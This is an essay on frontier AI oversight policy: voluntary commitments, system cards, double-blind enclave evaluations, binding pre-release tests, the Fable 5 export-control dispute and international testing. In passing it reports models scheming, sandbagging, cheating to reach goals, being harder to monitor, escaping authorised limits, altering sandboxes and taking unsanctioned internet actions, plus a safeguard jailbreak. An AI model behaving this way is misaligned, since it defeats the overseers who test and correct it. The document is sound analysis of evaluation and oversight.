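The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) could enforce companies' promises nationally under its power to act against unfair or deceptive business practices. It has to show that a company's statement or omission was likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably, and was important enough to affect their choices.

Suppose a signatory of the Accord hires an auditor on 30 December to meet the deadline, and in January its website tells business customers that independent auditors check its safety controls. In April an employee reveals that the auditor has not started work. The FTC could argue that the website's claim was false and that it would matter to a bank choosing between two AI products. The FTC would have a harder case if the company had made the promise only in a White House document, because consumers may never have seen it. It would have almost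 no case over the January board meeting, since the companies said only that they "will aim" to hold it.

Even a successful case might bring no immediate fine. The FTC usually obtains an order first and can seek large penalties if the company breaks it. In 2011 it accused Facebook of breaking its privacy promises and settled for an order without a fine. In 2019 it collected $5 billion after accusing Facebook of violating that order. A penalty that came eight years later would be little use when the technology changes every few months. The president also appoints the commissioners, and the administration that negotiated the Accord has presented it as voluntary, so the commissioners may not want to test it in court.

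Like SB 53, consumer law gives lawyers a reason to advise developers to promise less. It also lets developers say nothing, since a company that never promised a secure sandbox can't be liable for breaking that promise. SB 53 at least requires large developers to publish a framework.

### What to watch in 2027

The Accord will be a better test than the 2023 promises were, because its milestones are due by the end of January 2027. An announcement that the companies had met them would be weak evidence. It would be stronger evidence if the companies named their auditors, published what the auditors may examine and admitted any missed deadlines. Wang and colleagues recommend a public report after six months, which would be due at the end of March.

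Microsoft and Amazon both train large models but did not sign the Accord, so they are a useful comparison. If they also appoint outside auditors by spring, customers or regulators are probably driving the change, and the Accord had less to do with it. If only the signatories appoint them, the promise probably had some effect.

The most informative cases will be those where keeping a promise goes against a company's interests. If a developer held back a profitable model because its framework required it, that would be strong evidence for the voluntary approach, particularly if a rival was about to release something similar. An unflattering report from Apollo in spring 2027 would also be strong evidence for it if OpenAI let Apollo publish the report largely intact. If a company rewrote its framework shortly before a model crossed one of the framework's limits, or let an evaluator's contract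 lapse after a critical report, that would be strong evidence against voluntary promises.

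## What should be published and what kept secret?

Publishing test results makes it easier to check whether a company has tested a model properly, but publication also carries risks. A detailed account of a cyberattack can help future attackers, and test results can give competitors clues about how a developer built its model. Published test questions may also end up in the training data of later models, even by accident, and those models can then score well without being more capable. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing et al., 2026) cites research that found strong evidence of leaked benchmark data in roughly half of 31 models.

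The main problem with secrecy is that outsiders can't correct mistakes they can't see. Google DeepMind published a safety case (a structured argument that a risk is acceptably low) claiming that its model was unable to scheme against its developers. Because the argument was public, Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues (2026) could review it. Their paper, *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, identified substantive new concerns that affected how far the argument applied.

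Some information needs to stay secret for longer than the rest. A software flaw is much less useful to attackers once most users have installed the patch, and testers can publish a test question when they stop using it. But instructions for making a pathogen more dangerous could remain harmful for decades.

### What a reader can check in a system card

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5.5 (22 September 2026) contains some claims that anyone with an account can check. For example, Anthropic reports that Opus 5.5 gave harmless answers to single questions slightly less often than Opus 5 did, mainly when the questions were about illegal substances. A reader can ask both models similar questions and compare the answers. The results won't match Anthropic's figures exactly, but they would probably reveal a large error in them.

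Readers have to take other results on trust. Anthropic tested Opus 5.5 as an agent without the extra safeguards it applies in production, and found that the model refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison. Customers use the model with those safeguards on, so they can't easily repeat the test. The result is still fairly credible, because a company has little reason to invent bad news about its own product. Anthropic's statement that it found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak is harder to judge, because its value as evidence depends on how thoroughly the testers searched.

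The biological claims are the hardest to check. Anthropic treats Opus 5.5 as having "CB-1" capabilities, meaning it could help someone with basic technical training make a known weapon. The company judged that the model did not reach "CB-2", the level at which a model could replace the rare experts needed to develop a new weapon. An outsider would need skilled biologists, dangerous test material and a version of the model with fewer safeguards to check this judgement.

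The card's summary doesn't specify what result would have put Opus 5.5 over the CB-2 threshold. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz makes the same complaint about Anthropic's November card for Claude Mythos 5.2. That card reports that the teams' work in one biology exercise would have taken an estimated 15 working days to reproduce without the model, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. Readers can't tell how high the figure would have to go before Anthropic changed its decision.

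The summary for Opus 5.5 also says that external testing supported Anthropic's judgement of the model's ability to do AI research, but it doesn't name the tester or give a result. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published three weeks earlier, at least named METR. Naming the tester lets readers look for the tester's own account.

METR's later report on Anthropic shows why this matters. Without it, readers would have had only Anthropic's word that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the company's threshold for automating AI research. Mowshowitz objected to that conclusion, citing METR's new estimate that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. The estimate doesn't settle the argument, and it concerned a different, unreleased model, although Mowshowitz thinks the two are close in capability.

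Readers can sometimes check an argument without seeing all the evidence. The Opus 5.5 card relies on Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) for the claim that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment is low. The report divides the argument into numbered claims and lists ways it could be wrong, including that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes. A critic can therefore say which step fails, as Barrett and colleagues did with Google DeepMind's argument.

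A card can also include information that readers would struggle to discover. OpenAI disclosed in its card for GPT-6 Astra that the model was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. Customers could hardly have found this out, because they don't see the raw reasoning that OpenAI's monitors read. California's SB 53 now requires a transparency report with each new frontier model, but it leaves developers a lot of freedom over this kind of detail.

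### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) gives 13 companies an average score of 40 out of 100, down from 58 the year before. According to Stanford University (2025), the companies fell into three groups, averaging around 75, 35 and 15.

Changes to the index may account for part of the fall. The new indicators covered how companies acquire data, how people use the models and how companies monitor that use. The researchers also added Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI, and xAI's low score helped pull the average down. Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute, points out that individual companies' scores also fell. Meta's dropped from 60 to 31, though the new indicators might explain part of that.

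Some scores may also reflect how much each company helped the researchers. Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) shows that seven companies, including OpenAI and Google, submitted their own transparency reports. The researchers prepared the other six themselves, including those for Anthropic and xAI, and could have missed information the companies would have pointed out.

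A company's customers seem to affect how much it discloses. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* reports that the four companies selling mainly to other businesses scored about five times as many points as the rest for transparency on "upstream" matters, meaning the data, labour and computing power that go into a model. This may be because business customers ask more questions before they buy.

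The index is less useful for judging security tests. IBM earned its top score for Granite 3.3, which was not a frontier model, and a company can be open about its training data without having tested its model well. The edition covers older models, such as OpenAI's o3, Claude 4 and Grok 3, so it is little help in judging the cards published in autumn 2026.

### The public, regulators and cleared evaluators

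The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* on biological tests sorts information into three tiers by who should see it. The public would get the main findings, an outline of the method and the study's limitations. Trusted networks would also get the full threat scenarios and detailed results. Specific weaknesses, training data and private datasets would stay confidential.

Other kinds of information could be divided in a similar way. The table shows what could be shared with the public, a regulator and a cleared evaluator (an expert whom the government has vetted to handle secret material). Each column adds to the one before.

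| Item | Public | Regulator | Cleared evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber test result | Success rate, number of runs, conditions and known errors | Exact model version, the developer's own results and later fixes | The attack route, unpatched flaws and the test itself |
| Biological test result | Kind of threat, outline of the method, main finding and limitations | Full threat scenario and detailed results | Test questions, dangerous answers and specific weaknesses |
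| Security failure | What happened, when, who was affected and what changed | Full timeline, internal records and reasons for any delay | Working attack code and any route that is still open |

AISI's account of Zero Energy contains roughly what the first column lists for a cyber test, and it didn't give anyone a usable attack. A regulator with the extra material could check whether the developer had described its model accurately, and a cleared evaluator could repeat the test.

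Biological results need more caution, because nobody can patch the human body the way they patch software. The Frontier Model Forum says that the right tier for some information may depend on the result. This is sensible because a model's success at a dangerous task is more useful to an attacker than its failure. But it could also mean that the public learns the least about the most dangerous results. Developers could reduce this problem by deciding before a test which headline findings they will publish regardless of the outcome.

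After a security failure, a company may want to hide embarrassing facts as well as technical details. Secrecy is harder to justify in these cases, because the company can usually describe what went wrong without publishing the attack code, and other organisations may need to protect themselves quickly.

Published information alone may not be enough to check a company's claims about its own failures. OpenAI says, based on tests it ran after the Hugging Face break-in, that the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented it. The public can only compare this claim with OpenAI's other statements. A regulator could demand the records of those tests, and a cleared evaluator could repeat the attack in an isolated copy of the system with the safeguards switched on. An evaluator who found the claim false would still need permission to tell the public, at least in general terms.

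### What a good report should contain

Suppose a developer reports that its model scored 60% on a virology test. The figure means little unless readers know how virologists scored, whether the model could use a search engine and whether the testers counted refusals as wrong answers.

McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, propose a standard for reporting such tests. It asks developers to explain:

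- how the test relates to a real threat;
- how its designers wrote and graded the questions;
- what the testers did to bring out the model's full ability;
- how the model and any human comparison group performed;
- how the results affected the developer's judgement of the risk.

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) uses STREAM to compare the reports on o3, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each report contained useful details that the others lacked, so the developers could improve their reports by copying one another. All three reports were weaker on sample questions and exact test conditions. Developers may have good reason to withhold a question about a pathogen, but they have less reason to withhold how many attempts the model had.

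STREAM's first version covers only chemical and biological benchmarks, so it leaves out trials in which people use a model to plan laboratory work. It also can't show whether a developer is telling the truth. A developer could satisfy the standard by describing a poor test perfectly, although readers could then see that the test was poor.

Other bodies have published broader advice for evaluators. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's innovation department (ISED), recommends stating what a test is for and documenting its metrics, data and procedure. SecureBio follows its own principles and the AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1 standard. It has published reports on its pre-release tests separately from the developers, including one on GPT-5.5. Readers can compare a separate report with the developer's card, which they can't do when the card contains the only summary of an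 outside evaluator's work.

### Testing without revealing the test or the model

An evaluator who sends secret questions through a developer's normal interface has to trust the developer not to keep them. The developer could hand over the model's weights instead, but then the evaluator might leak them. Contracts and promises not to store prompts reduce these risks, but they depend on both sides keeping their word and making no mistakes.

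In a double-blind evaluation, the developer can't see the test and the evaluator can't see the model. The method relies on a secure enclave, a protected computing environment whose hardware encrypts everything in its memory, so that even the owner of the computer shouldn't be able to read it. Trask and colleagues describe the process:

1. One side rents the enclave. That side can switch the enclave off but has no other special control.
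2. The chip produces a signed digital fingerprint of the software it is running, and both sides check that this is the software they expected.
3. The developer uploads the model and its code, and the evaluator uploads the questions and the code that runs the test.
4. Each side reviews and approves the other's code. Either can hide parts that contain trade secrets, as long as a program confirms that the hidden parts use only approved functions, none of which can send data out.
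5. The enclave runs the test and releases the result to whichever side the two have agreed on.

*Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes an early trial in 2024 by OpenMined, Anthropic and AISI. The trial used GPT-2, an old public model, and five rows of a public biology dataset, so neither side had a real secret to protect. The process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds. Moving the files, running the test and returning the results took 1 minute and 11 seconds, and people spent nearly all the remaining time preparing and approving the test.

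The first trial with real secrets took place in 2026, and Google DeepMind announced it on 27 August in Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026), *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*. AVERI, a research institute that works on AI auditing, tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite with unused questions from MLCommons, an industry group that produces benchmarks. The questions covered weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime. Singapore's AI Safety Institute then tested the model with its own private questions. OpenMined, whose PySyft software coordinated the tests, says that neither evaluator could see the model's weights and that Google DeepMind could not see the questions or answers.

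AVERI still had to trust Google more than the method's name suggests. Some of Google's code remained closed, so AVERI couldn't inspect all of it or confirm that it used only approved functions, a limitation AVERI knew about and accepted. Google's own services also signed and verified the enclave's fingerprint. An enclave protects its users as long as the cloud provider and the chip maker don't work together against them, but in this trial Google was both the cloud provider and the model's owner.

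The pilot shows that two organisations can run a set of questions in this way on a small commercial model using a single graphics chip. Trask and colleagues don't report the model's score, so readers can learn about the method from the pilot but not about Gemini's safety. The largest models need many connected chips, which nobody in the project has tried yet. Trask and colleagues speculate that enclaves could also help with cyber tests, because a model that altered its sandbox would change the fingerprint and stop the run. That would be valuable after the break-ins of 2026.

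CAISI's work with OpenMined is at an earlier stage. According to NIST's *Announcement* (2026), the research will use PySyft and inform voluntary standards. The announcement reports no results, and its examples of what to measure are effects on the workforce and productivity, not weapons or cyberattacks.

### Classified benchmarks

A double-blind evaluation could let a government run a secret test without showing it to the developer. But this method wouldn't establish whether the test was a good one, which is the main worry about the classified cyber benchmark under EO 14409.

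Governments have good reasons to keep the test questions secret. Some may depend on software flaws that users haven't patched, or on what intelligence agencies know about foreign hackers. If the score that triggers a review were public too, a developer might train its model to score just below it.

But careful experts still make mistakes when they build tests. AISI disclosed the router error in Zero Energy, so readers could allow for it. If the NSA's benchmark had a similar error, no independent researcher could notice it.

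The Federation of American Scientists compares its proposal for outside assessors to FedRAMP, the programme through which the US government approves cloud services. Assessors with security clearances could look for errors without publishing the questions, but everyone else would also have to trust the assessors.

Without revealing the questions, the agencies could also publish how many tasks the benchmark contains, which broad skills it covers and how many attempts each model gets. None of this would help an attacker much, yet as of early November the administration had not published the framework it completed in August.

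Another option is to run the classified benchmark on open-weight models and publish the scores. Researchers could then compare those scores with their own tests of the same models. If the benchmark ranked a weak model far above a strong one, they would have reason to suspect a mistake, though they would probably miss smaller errors. The agencies would also have to ensure that the scores didn't reveal the threshold.

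Questions about software flaws also become less sensitive once most users have installed the patches. The agencies could then declassify old questions and let outsiders examine them. By then the government would already have used the test to make decisions, but it could at least avoid repeating the test's mistakes in the next one.

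## Should a test result be able to stop a release?

A bad test result can affect a release in four ways. The tester can advise the developer but leave the decision to them. The developer can delay the release to fix a problem or give others time to prepare. The release can come with conditions, such as limits on who may use the model or which functions they get. Or someone with the power to block the release can do so.

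| Effect | Where it exists now | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Advice | CAISI's and AISI's testing agreements | The developer |
| Delay | Up to 30 days of government access under EO 14409 | The developer, which can decline |
| Conditions on access | Trusted partners under EO 14409; US export controls | Developer and officials together for partners; the Commerce Department for exports |
| Refusal | EU AI Act, in the most serious cases | The European Commission |

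No American or EU law makes a developer pass a government test before it can release a frontier model. The European Commission can restrict or recall a model, but developers don't need its approval beforehand.

### The case for approval before release

Under an approval system, the developer has to show that its model is safe enough, as a drug company does with a new medicine. Without one, the government has to show that the model is dangerous, often after people have started using it. Supporters of approval argue that this is too late to prevent some harm. Developers can't take back open-weight models, and withdrawing a closed one doesn't help the victims of an attack that has already happened.

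*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung et al., 2023) describes two kinds of licence. A deployment licence would let a developer release a model widely for as long as it met a set of safety standards. A development licence would apply earlier, because someone could steal or leak a model before its release. Anderljung and colleagues warned that licensing might burden developers too heavily for the risks of 2023, but thought it could become justified if models began to pose a severe threat to public safety. OpenAI has since given GPT-6 Astra the highest rating on its own scale for cyber capabilities, so models may now pose such a threat through cyberattacks.

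Licensing once had support inside the industry. *Certified Safe* (2024), a detailed proposal for approval rules, cites Sam Altman's testimony to the US Senate in favour of licensing requirements and risk assessments before deployment. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, also included licensing in their 2023 framework.

On 29 September 2025 the two senators introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, which would have the Department of Energy evaluate advanced models. Accounts of the bill differ on what would stop a release. Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025) reports that a developer couldn't deploy a model until it met the required safety criteria. MeriTalk reports that a developer would have to take part and submit information before deployment. Chemical Facility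 Security News' *Review* (2025) points out that the bill gives the department no power to regulate developers or their models, which fits MeriTalk's account better. If MeriTalk is right, a developer that cooperated could still release a model that did terribly in the evaluation.

The bill would impose a fine of at least $1 million a day on developers that don't comply, according to Legisletter's *S. 2938*. A company with annual revenue of $50 billion takes in about $137 million a day, so the minimum fine alone might not deter it. The bill provides no new funding for the tests, and Legisletter lists no progress since the Senate referred it to a committee.

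### The case against

Opponents doubt that the tests are good enough to be binding. AISI is one of the best-funded testers, yet its own review missed the router error in Zero Energy. A developer can dispute a flawed result that is only advisory, but a flawed binding result could keep a useful model from the public or give a dangerous one official approval.

They also expect queues. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) cites Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, who observed that companies had recently released six models in three months. Suppose a licensing office can review one model at a time, each review takes 30 days, and a new model arrives every 15 days, starting on day 0. The sixth model arrives on day 75 and its review ends on day 180, so its developer waits 105 days. The queue would be shorter if the government could find and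 hire more reviewers.

Large companies can afford staff to handle an approval process and often know the officials involved. A threshold based on computing power spares small businesses, but a new company trying to reach the frontier could still struggle. Frazier and Rozenshtein warn that officials who help choose trusted partners can favor some companies over others. They still considered a voluntary 90-day review worth its drawbacks, given the cyber threat.

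*From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026), an analysis by the risk intelligence firm RANE, warns that American limits on releases and exports could hand Chinese rivals a victory. A Chinese company that publishes its model's weights online doesn't need an American licence, so an approval requirement would mainly bind American developers. This argument has less force if the review also catches weaknesses that foreign hackers would otherwise use.

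Approval also gives politicians power over the companies. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, argues that an administration could demand concessions from a developer, including restrictions on speech, in exchange for letting it earn revenue. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, similarly warns that officials could secretly give one political party early access to a powerful model before an election and refuse it to the other. The protections in a licensing statute would reduce this danger, but the administration could still influence the officials who apply it.

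### The order that President Trump called off in May

For a few days in May 2026, the Trump administration appeared to be considering mandatory review. The New York Times reported on 4 May that the administration might require government oversight of models before their release, according to AFP's *White House weighs vetting AI models before public release* (2026). But officials hadn't settled on a plan. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reports that some wanted the government to see new models first without being able to block them.

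On 6 May, Kevin Hassett, the president's economic adviser, described a stricter system. Bloomberg Government's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026) quotes him as saying models that might create vulnerabilities should be released only "after they've been proven safe, just like an FDA drug". The FDA approves medicines in the United States.

By the time the White House planned a signing for 21 May, the draft had become voluntary. It gave the government up to 90 days with a model and already contained the clause disclaiming any licensing requirement. Days earlier, Steve Bannon and more than 60 other supporters of the president had urged him to make testing mandatory.

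The White House cancelled the ceremony about three hours before it was due to start, when some invited executives were already flying to Washington. David Sacks, the president's former AI adviser, had called Trump that morning. Frazier and Rozenshtein report that Sacks passed on industry fears that voluntary review would turn into licensing and slow American companies. According to Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026), Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Elon Musk of xAI also spoke to Trump shortly before the cancellation. Trump told reporters that he didn't want to get in the way of America's lead over China.

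He signed a revised order on 2 June without a ceremony. According to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), the order cut the government's access from 90 days to 30, although some in the industry had wanted 14. Fortune (2026) quotes a White House statement that the administration was "NOT conducting oversight of all new models".

Frazier and Rozenshtein warned on 26 May that without a settled process, the government would improvise under pressure when a dangerous model appeared, and would probably overreach. The June order started to create a process, but officials hadn't finished it when the first dispute came ten days later.

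### The restriction on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released two versions of one model on 9 June. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for the general public, while Claude Mythos 5 had fewer and went to a small group of partners working on cyber defence.

- **12 June:** At 5:21 p.m. in Washington, Anthropic received a Commerce Department letter barring foreign nationals from using either model without a licence. The ban covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone.
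- **26 June:** Commerce let a set of American organisations use Mythos 5 again.
- **30 June:** Commerce lifted the controls on both models.
- **1 July:** Anthropic restored public access to Fable 5.

On paper, Commerce had imposed a condition on access. In practice it withdrew a product from the market for 19 days.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the decision to a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic says all eight other models it tested, including its much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) argues that withdrawing models over such narrow jailbreaks would essentially halt all new frontier releases.

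Anthropic had a lot of revenue at stake, so there is reason to treat its account with some caution. S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, who oversees export controls, told a House committee in July that the decision rested on the government's own evaluation of the risk. He named CAISI as the body that does such assessments. But Anthropic says CAISI tested its safeguards from both before and after the dispute and agreed that both sets were extraordinarily strong. If so, it is hard to see which test result justified the ban.

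Anthropic trained a new classifier, a small AI system that checks requests and answers, to block the reported technique. It stops the technique more than 99% of the time but also blocks harmless coding requests more often. Commerce lifted the controls after Anthropic promised to report security risks and to work with the government on how it releases current and future models. Baran (2026) notes in *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that Commerce reserved the right to bring the controls back.

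### Whether using a model is an export

Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which privately tells a company that it needs a licence for a particular export. Commerce has used such letters fairly regularly for chip exports to China, according to Just Security, a law and policy journal. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls this letter the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

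Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines the two legal provisions the letter relied on. One, 15 C.F.R. § 744.22, concerns military-intelligence uses by users from certain countries, including China and Russia, but Commerce applied it to foreigners from every country. The other, 50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1), allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security.

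Under the export rules, giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as exporting it to that person's home country. But Fable 5's users see only its answers, not its weights or code. Commerce said in 2016 that potential access to technology alone doesn't count as an export, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. Commerce could reply that a rival can use a model's answers to train a copy. The Harvard essay questions whether this is enough, because the rules also exempt compiled software, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes turn it back into readable code.

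The company Legion Legaltech sued on 23 June, a week before Commerce lifted the controls. Two Democrats and two Republicans in the House had already questioned Commerce in the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on frontier model export controls* (2026). They asked what evidence it required, whether other models had the same ability, and whether Anthropic had been given a chance to fix the problem.

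The dispute affected other developers too. On 26 June, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and on 8 July Axios reported that the administration had cleared a broad release. OpenAI said this kind of process shouldn't become the long-term default. Kessler told Congress that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they avoid the voluntary route. The Center for American Progress calls the result licensing in all but name.

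That description is more accurate about the government's power than about its procedure. A proper licensing system would have a test threshold and a way for a developer to show that its model was below it. Officials held back two companies' models within a month, but they published neither.

### Developers' decisions on their own tests

Developers have imposed conditions and delays on themselves. When OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra's cyber capabilities Critical in September 2026, it still released the model, but the public version refuses advanced cyber requests. Axios reported that only a small group of testers would get the full cyber functions. Anthropic had made a similar choice with Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

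OpenAI went further with GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported on 28 September that the company had shelved a public release planned for October because the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests. OpenAI released a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in mid-November.

This is good evidence that a company will sometimes act on a bad result when no law requires it. OpenAI's staff also knew much more about the model than Commerce seems to have known about Fable 5. But OpenAI was under investigation over the Hugging Face break-in, so another escape would have been unusually damaging. A company under less public scrutiny might have released the model. The public also hears when a company stops a release, but rarely when its managers overrule a worried tester.

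### Proposals for a power to halt a model

Some recent proposals would let officials halt a dangerous model without making every developer seek approval. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes a draft bill that Anthropic gave members of Congress. The government could block a model only if the model could foreseeably cause a disaster soon, on the scale that California's SB 53 calls catastrophic, meaning over 50 people dead or badly hurt, or damage above $1 billion. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Commerce would also have to persuade a federal judge, so the bill seems to rule out another letter like the one of 12 June.

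California officials proposed a faster procedure in a 16 November report. State officials could order an immediate halt if they had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe, and the developer could then challenge the order in court, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. The recommendations have no legal force unless the legislature adopts them.

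The proposals differ on whether people could keep using a model during a dispute. Anthropic's bill would let them continue until a judge acted, while California's proposal would make them stop first. The attack on Hugging Face lasted three days, so a slow court could act too late against a model that is already causing harm. But the Fable 5 dispute shows how much disruption a hasty order can cause. A court hearing within a day or two would reduce both problems.

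### What a delay costs

Suppose a measure of capability, such as the length of the tasks that an AI agent can complete, doubles every four months, or about 120 days. In 30 days it grows by a factor of 2^(30/120), or about 1.19. If a developer waits 30 days to release a model, the best unreviewed rival may therefore be about 19% ahead on that measure by the release date. The table compares the three review periods discussed in May and June, and adds a slower doubling time.

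| Delay | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 8 months |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days (sought by some in industry) | 1.08 | 1.04 |
| 30 days (signed order) | 1.19 | 1.09 |
| 90 days (May draft) | 1.68 | 1.30 |

A delay would also use up part of the lead that closed models have over open-weight ones, which AISI measured at four to seven months. Thirty days would be between a seventh and a quarter of that lead, and 90 days could be most of it.

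These figures probably overstate how much a 30-day review would set developers back. Developers can keep training the next model during the review, and they need some of that time for their own tests anyway. If every model comes out 30 days late, a developer stays 30 days behind where it would have been, rather than falling further behind with each release. The gap would grow only if each review also slowed work on the next model, for example by keeping the developer's engineers from using the model under review.

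The calculation also doesn't measure value, since a model that can complete tasks that are 19% longer isn't necessarily 19% more useful or dangerous. A month's delay could leave a hospital without a useful tool for that time, or let it patch a flaw that the new model would have helped attackers find.

### The evidence a binding test would need

A binding test can stop a model that is safe enough to release (a false alarm) or pass one that isn't (a miss). Lawmakers would need to know how often each mistake happens.

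Suppose a rule blocks the release of any model that succeeds in at least half its attempts at a simulated attack. With ten attempts, a model whose true success rate is 40% would be blocked 37% of the time by chance, and a model with a true rate of 60% would be allowed 17% of the time. With 40 attempts, these error rates fall to 13% and 7%. More attempts reduce the effect of chance, but they can't correct a badly designed test or stop a model from failing the attack on purpose.

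False alarms matter more if dangerous models are rare. Imagine 100 models, of which five are too dangerous to release. A test that catches 80% of the dangerous models and wrongly flags 10% of the others would stop four dangerous models and nine or ten safe ones. About 70% of the models stopped would be safe. That error rate might be acceptable for a two-week pause, but hardly for a permanent ban.

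Measuring these rates requires models whose true abilities are known. Researchers can train a model to hide an ability and see whether testers find it, as in AISI's 2025 exercise on sandbagging. They can also have two teams test the same model separately, and check after release whether users got it to do things the testers had concluded it couldn't do. To be 95% confident that a test misses fewer than one dangerous model in 20, researchers would need to try it on 59 dangerous models without a miss. There are too few frontier models for that, so most of the evidence would have to come from smaller models built for the purpose, which may not behave like the largest ones.

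Safeguard tests also need a comparison. Anthropic says every safeguard in the industry is vulnerable to some narrow jailbreak. If that is true, a rule that blocked any model with a jailbreak would block every model. A useful test would measure how much more an attacker can do with the jailbreak than with other available models, and how much skill the jailbreak takes to use.

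## Should governments share models and results with one another?

Two teams can find out how often a test goes wrong by testing the same model separately. Two governments could do this, but only if both have access to the model. Developers own the models, so "sharing" one usually means a government lets a company give foreign testers early access. Governments can also share test results, or just the questions and code they use for testing.

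### The arguments for sharing and for going first

People use the same few models all over the world, and an attack can start in one country and cause damage in another. For example, OpenAI's agents got into Australia's Medicare portal, although Australia was not involved in the test. In December 2025 the British government's technology department, DSIT, argued that governments need a global approach to evaluation because companies develop and deploy AI globally.

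Sharing tests also saves skilled labor, which is scarce. AISI took five months to build the Zero Energy test, but a dozen runs of it with GPT-6.2 Astra cost about $2,000 at the median price. If ten governments each built a similar test, they would spend 50 months of work in total, when nine of them could use the first government's test.

A foreign tester may also be more willing than a company's own government to embarrass that company. Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026) argues that governing frontier AI depends on technically credible institutions, not on competition between countries. It cites AISI, which found that every model it tested sometimes cheated to reach a goal.

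The first argument against early sharing is self-defence. If a new model can break into government networks, officials want time to find and fix weak points before more people can use it. Each extra tester is also another place where a model or a working jailbreak could leak. An AISI exercise in July 2026 gives this worry some support, because agents in it, most of them running on Claude Mythos 5, took unsanctioned actions on the live internet.

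*Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, reports that the United States also gave national security as the reason for its export controls of 12 June. But Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) points out that the ban covered cyber defenders from America's international partners, who could have used the models to protect allied networks.

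Security is a good reason for a head start, but a weaker reason to keep allies out until release. American and British hospitals often run the same software, so a flaw in it endangers both.

### The 2024 memorandum and the international network

On 1 April 2024, Britain's technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, and the US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, signed a memorandum of understanding on AI safety. The two countries' AI safety institutes would develop a common approach to testing, share information about models' abilities and risks, and look into exchanging staff. They also planned at least one joint testing exercise on a publicly available model. Later that year, the institutes tested two models together before release. The memorandum stated what the governments intended to do, so it gave neither side a right to see the other's models.

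In November 2024, officials met in San Francisco to launch a wider group, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. China is not a member. *UK, US, EU Authorities Gather in San Francisco to Discuss AI Safety* (Jackson, 2024) reports that the members signed a mission statement and that the launch brought more than $11 million for research into AI-generated content.

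The network has since dropped "safety" from its name, as its British and American members did. According to Digital Watch's *Global network strengthens AI measurement and evaluation*, it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science after a meeting in San Diego in late 2025, where Britain took over as coordinator.

The members met again in Seoul in 2026. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) says the members had completed their first guidance for outside evaluators. The guidance covers how to choose a benchmark, bring out a model's full ability, keep useful records and make results comparable. Comparability had been a problem since the network's first exercise.

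### One model, three different scores

In October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes ran the same tests on Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta. They chose easy public benchmarks to study the testing process, not the model. One had primary-school maths problems. Another tested reading comprehension and included questions that the text didn't answer, to see whether the model would make up answers. *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*, from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, reports the scores.

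| Institute | Maths score (%) | Reading score (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 89.9, corrected to 96.2 | 77.5 |
| United Kingdom | 94.8 | 73.3 |
| United States | 96.4 | 82.7 |

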